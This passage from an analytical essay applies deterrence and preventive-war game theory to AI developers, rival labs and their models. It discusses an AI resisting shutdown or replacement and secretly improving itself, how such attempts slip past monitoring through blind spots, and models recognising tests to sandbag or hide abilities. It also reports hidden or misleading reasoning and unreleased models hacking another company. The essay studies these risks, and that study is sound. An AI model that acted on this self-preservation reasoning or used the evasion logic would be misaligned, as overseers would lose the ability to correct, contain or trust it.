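| An AI fears another AI | Either of them | Improving itself, or gathering compute and money | Disabling the other AI or taking its resources |

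### Models that companies keep to themselves

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the few early cases on public record. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it and kept Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in-house for over a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had an equally capable model.

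By 2026 companies also had models that they did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. Anthropic rated it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then the top of its range, according to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also judged the advance smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) had called a "striking leap" in April.

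The gap seems to have been wider by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these safely. The sources are anonymous, but the unreleased models' results support their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

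Public comparisons of AI models leave out those that companies have not released. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best released closed models by four months on average. If the leading company had held its best model back for six months and the open developer had held nothing back, the real gap between their best models would be ten months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce", since open models stay close behind despite less compute and worse data. This is decent evidence about the methods behind released models, but weaker evidence about models that nobody outside the companies has used.

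Companies mostly don't hide that they are building stronger AI. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and disclosed Model 2's existence to every competitor in its August report. A rival therefore knows that a programme exists but not how far along it is. This is closer to Bas and Coe's 2012 model, in which only the programme's progress is uncertain, than to Debs and Monteiro's.

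A rival would most like to know how much the hidden models speed up the research that leads to the next ones. After the August report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends. METR, an outside evaluator, found the same in its tests. These findings are evidence against a hidden intelligence explosion at Anthropic at that time, although they concern a model that the company was about to release.

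### What the law makes companies disclose

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require companies to disclose little about AI they develop and use internally, and most duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders.

California's 2025 law SB 53 goes somewhat further. It requires developers of AI models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train to publish a report on each new model when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. These larger developers must send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state can keep the summaries from the public.

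Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must tell the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations or the company learns that it will. The company must then assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers a model it never sells.

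Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some only proposed, and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. Courts or regulators might therefore extend existing duties to hidden models. Companies have also made their own commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says only that risk assessments "may" take place during development, as well as after release.

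These duties mainly concern how dangerous an AI model is, but a competitor would rather know how strong it is and what it is doing for research. The most useful details go to officials in confidential summaries, which could help California prevent an accident but do nothing to reassure the Chinese government.

### Why companies race instead of attacking

A company that fears a rival's hidden progress has no lawful way to destroy that progress. Its managers could go to prison for hacking the rival or sabotaging a data centre, and the company might not survive. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the company is a deterrer that leaves its target alone because an attack would harm the deterrer more than letting the target arm.

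Unlike the deterrer in that model, a company can respond by building its own strength. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and catch up. Companies can also sue each other, hire away each other's researchers or lobby for rules that hurt a competitor. Those moves can be expensive, but none reliably stops a project before it succeeds.

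This cycle gives the leader a reason to keep its best models in-house, where rivals cannot study them. Stix and colleagues add that selling access to an AI may soon earn less than using it for the company's own research, if doing so could turn hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions. They think companies may stop releasing their most advanced systems, which would make the race look calmer while each company put all its effort into internal work.

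The danger is then that competitors cut back on safety, as in the race models. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. If both statements are true, competition has not removed all caution, but outsiders cannot tell whether such a delay is long enough.

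A government, unlike a company, can go to war over a rival's progress in AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. In the United States, companies would hold most of that private information. A foreign government would have to guess what a few private laboratories were running, and it might attack a company that had never thought of itself as a party to the dispute.

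Companies could also involve their own governments. A laboratory losing ground to a foreign competitor would gain from exaggerating what that competitor might be hiding, as Iraqi defectors exaggerated what Iraq was hiding before 2003. Stix and colleagues also mention that companies might merge with future government projects. If that happened, hidden progress at a company would be hidden arming by a state.

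### Shutdown as a preventive attack

A developer can lawfully switch off its AI, a power no company has over a competitor. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat shutdown, retraining and total control as attacks, since each would keep the AI from pursuing its goals. Their argument concerns an AI with roughly human-level abilities that can anticipate people's decisions and has goals that conflict with theirs. They count an AI as having a goal if its actions tend to bring about certain outcomes, which does not require consciousness.

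A company would have an ordinary commercial reason to attack such an AI. If 40 per cent of the AI's goals overlap with the company's, a replacement with 80 per cent overlap would be worth more to the company. The AI cannot achieve its goals if the company deletes it or gives it new ones. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
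| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

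In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side would attack even if it could see everything the other was doing, so better monitoring would not help. But this result depends on the payoffs, which they chose for illustration, and they accept that other games might fit. In some of those games, each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. A developer that could confirm its AI was not secretly improving itself would then have much less reason to shut it down.

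### When secret self-improvement costs almost nothing

Stix and colleagues think that future AI systems used inside a company could write most of the code for their successors, run the experiments and add the results to the company's software themselves. An AI with such access could try to improve itself or its successor during its normal work. A state that arms in secret has to pay for factories and scientists, but the AI's effort would add almost no cost because it would use the company's chips and electricity.

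In the earlier two-period example, successful arming was worth 0.4 to the target and cost 0.05, so a detection probability of 0.875 was enough to prevent it. If the cost falls to 0.004, the same formula gives

1 − 0.004/0.4 = 0.99.

A developer that would catch nine attempts in ten could therefore deter an attempt that takes a lot of resources, but not one that takes few. The table shows the outcomes at that detection rate.

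| Cost of self-improvement | Cost of a shutdown to the developer | AI improves itself in secret | Chance of shutdown | Share of shutdowns that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | no shutdowns |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 77% | 97% | 21% |
| 0.004 | 0.02 | 34% | 93% | 63% |

In the bottom row, the developer loses only a fifth as much from a shutdown as in the other rows. Salib and Goldstein give a reason this could happen. The company gets the whole benefit of replacing a misaligned AI, but the rest of humanity would bear most of the harm if the AI fought back. A company that ignored the harm to others would act on a 5 per cent suspicion instead of a 25 per cent one.

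Most shutdowns in the bottom row were of an AI that had done nothing wrong. This is a much milder mistake for the developer than bombing the wrong country, because the developer can pause an AI, inspect it and restart it from saved files. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that a pause would keep the peace with a misaligned AI, which could expect a more permanent attack later and retaliate when it got the chance.

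### Why an AI might expect shutdown anyway

The 99 per cent figure comes from a game in which the target of an attack loses only what it spent on arming. An AI would lose much more if it were deleted, so the threat of deletion ought to deter it more strongly. But the threat can deter the AI only if it can avoid deletion by behaving well.

Suppose continuing to run is worth 0.2 to an AI. Successful self-improvement would raise this to 0.6 and protect the AI from replacement. Getting caught would mean deletion, worth 0. The attempt still lowers the AI's payoff by 0.004. The detection probability the developer needs to deter an attempt then depends on what happens to an AI that does not try.

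| Share of well-behaved AIs that the developer deletes anyway | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Half | 83% |
| All | over 99% |

Software companies routinely replace old products with new ones, so a strategic AI might reasonably assume that it will be replaced whatever it discloses. Iraq's leaders faced the same problem when they concluded that sanctions would stay whatever they disclosed. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that legal penalties add no deterrence if the AI already expects the worst. The problem is smaller if the AI's successor will pursue the same goals, because the AI then loses little by being replaced.

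One possible remedy is to give AIs a legal right not to be deleted, but Salib and Goldstein show that this would be fragile. In their example, an AI that humans exploit must still get a payoff of more than 1,000, or it would rather fight. Humans must still get more than 3,000 from exploiting it, or they would do better to leave it alone, and the AI could then profit by attacking them. If exploiting the AI is worth 5,000 to humans, they can meet both conditions by giving it 1,500. If it were worth only 3,999, no transfer could meet both. An AI would also have little reason to believe that people would respect its right as later AIs became more capable.

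Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might agree to look for a cancer treatment in return for some computing power to use as it likes. No court could enforce an agreement that neither side would destroy the other, because the destroyed side could not sue, but small repeated trades would give both sides something to lose. If trade doubled the value of continuing to run from 0.2 to 0.4, and self-improvement still added 0.4, the detection probability needed in the top row would fall from 66 to 50 per cent.

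This helps only while people have something worth buying. An AI that could take all the compute it wanted would gain nothing by trading for it.

### What owning the hardware is worth

A developer has a much better view of its AI than the US government ever had of Iraq. It owns the chips, stores the AI's files and can log what the AI does. One of Anthropic's earlier risk reports lists automatic checks on how staff use its coding tool, checks on proposed changes to the company's software, and security monitoring.

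Such checks can add up even if each is weak. Suppose that self-improvement takes ten steps and the developer has a 40 per cent chance of noticing each one. If these chances are independent, the developer has a 99.4 per cent chance of noticing at least one step, which is enough to deter even the low-effort attempt above. But if the AI has found a single blind spot that hides all ten steps, the chance of detection stays at 40 per cent.

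The August risk report that Mowshowitz discusses describes a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Stix and colleagues warn that AIs may soon write code faster than people can review it. A company could have other AIs review the code, but these might share the weaknesses or, in the worst case, the goals of the AIs that wrote it.

Logs also cover only the developer's own machines. Mills reports that unreleased AI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that developers have found their newest systems difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Salib and Goldstein treat present-day AIs as too weak for real strategic conflict because people can turn them off at once, but their example is GPT-4, which is several generations old. Mills's account does not show that any developer has lost the ability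 to shut down its own AI, but that ability is less reassuring if the AI can break into other companies' computers.

### Tests that an AI can recognise

A developer can also test an AI's capabilities directly, but AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models appeared to share their developers' aims only during tests. An AI could similarly hide an ability by doing badly on purpose.

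Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its AI has a dangerous ability, and its test would detect that ability, if it exists, 90 per cent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the developer's estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. But if the AI would recognise the test 60 per cent of the time and then conceal the ability, the test would detect it only 36 per cent of the time, and a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 14 per cent. The weapons inspections in Iraq raised the same problem, because finding no weapons is weaker evidence when a government might be hiding them.

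Developers have also tried reading the reasoning that AIs write before they answer. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or give a misleading account of it. A developer could therefore have a complete log of an AI's words and still misunderstand what it was doing.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that hidden ability could lead to a war between AIs and people even without secret self-improvement. Nobody has fought such a war, a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory, and AIs can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. Goldstein recognises that the two sides must also disagree about the odds, since two equally unsure sides can still agree on them. He expects them to disagree, partly because many people would assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent.

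The two sides would have to disagree widely about their chances of winning before a deal became impossible. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, a deal remains possible until their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent. People who were certain of winning could still make a deal with an AI that gave itself a 20 per cent chance, but not with one that gave itself 30 per cent.

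### Bargains over the off switch

Goldstein also applies Fearon's and Powell's commitment problem to AI, because some abilities appear suddenly as developers add data and compute, and an AI that improves itself could gain strength even faster.

The two sides would also be bargaining over sources of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, while one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would bring a limited shift in power. That may be too pessimistic, since in Powell's analysis a small shift need not lead to war. A limited right might therefore be acceptable if the developer could check that the AI kept to the limit.

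A war would also be hard to keep small. Goldstein points out that human enemies often rely on shared limits, such as sparing each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own for humans to spare. The data centres it runs in may be close to people's homes, so attacking it could kill people.

His proposals include better ways to measure AI abilities, a limit on how fast they grow, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. The limit on growth would directly reduce the shift in power, but it would also make secret self-improvement more tempting, since an AI that broke the limit would gain an advantage over those that kept to it. The limit therefore needs reliable detection, which is missing.

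### AI systems that face each other

AIs might come into conflict with each other even if each does exactly what its owner wants. Salib and Goldstein note that if two rival groups each build an AI that serves only their own interests, the AIs inherit the groups' dispute. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out a research programme on how to prevent such conflicts, using ideas from international relations, game theory and machine learning. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates conflict from two other ways groups of AIs can go wrong, failing to coordinate and colluding against people's interests. The seven risk factors it discusses include information that one AI has and another lacks, and problems of commitment and trust.

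Secret self-improvement would be harder to deter between two rival AIs than between a developer and its own AI, because neither AI would own the other's hardware or see its logs. Each might also be arming while trying to judge whether the other was. An AI that could copy its rival's research might prefer to catch up rather than attack, as companies do. An attack would make more sense if it expected the rival's lead to become permanent.

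*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make binding commitments that people cannot, for instance by showing each other the code that determines how they will act. If two AIs could bind themselves never to exploit a future advantage, Powell's problem would disappear, because neither would need to attack early.

The same ability could also cause a conflict. If two AIs each irrevocably committed to demanding 70 per cent of a disputed resource before learning of the other's commitment, they could not make a deal, although both would lose by fighting. Inspection would not rule out deception, because an AI could show its rival honest code on one set of chips while a stronger copy of it ran somewhere else.
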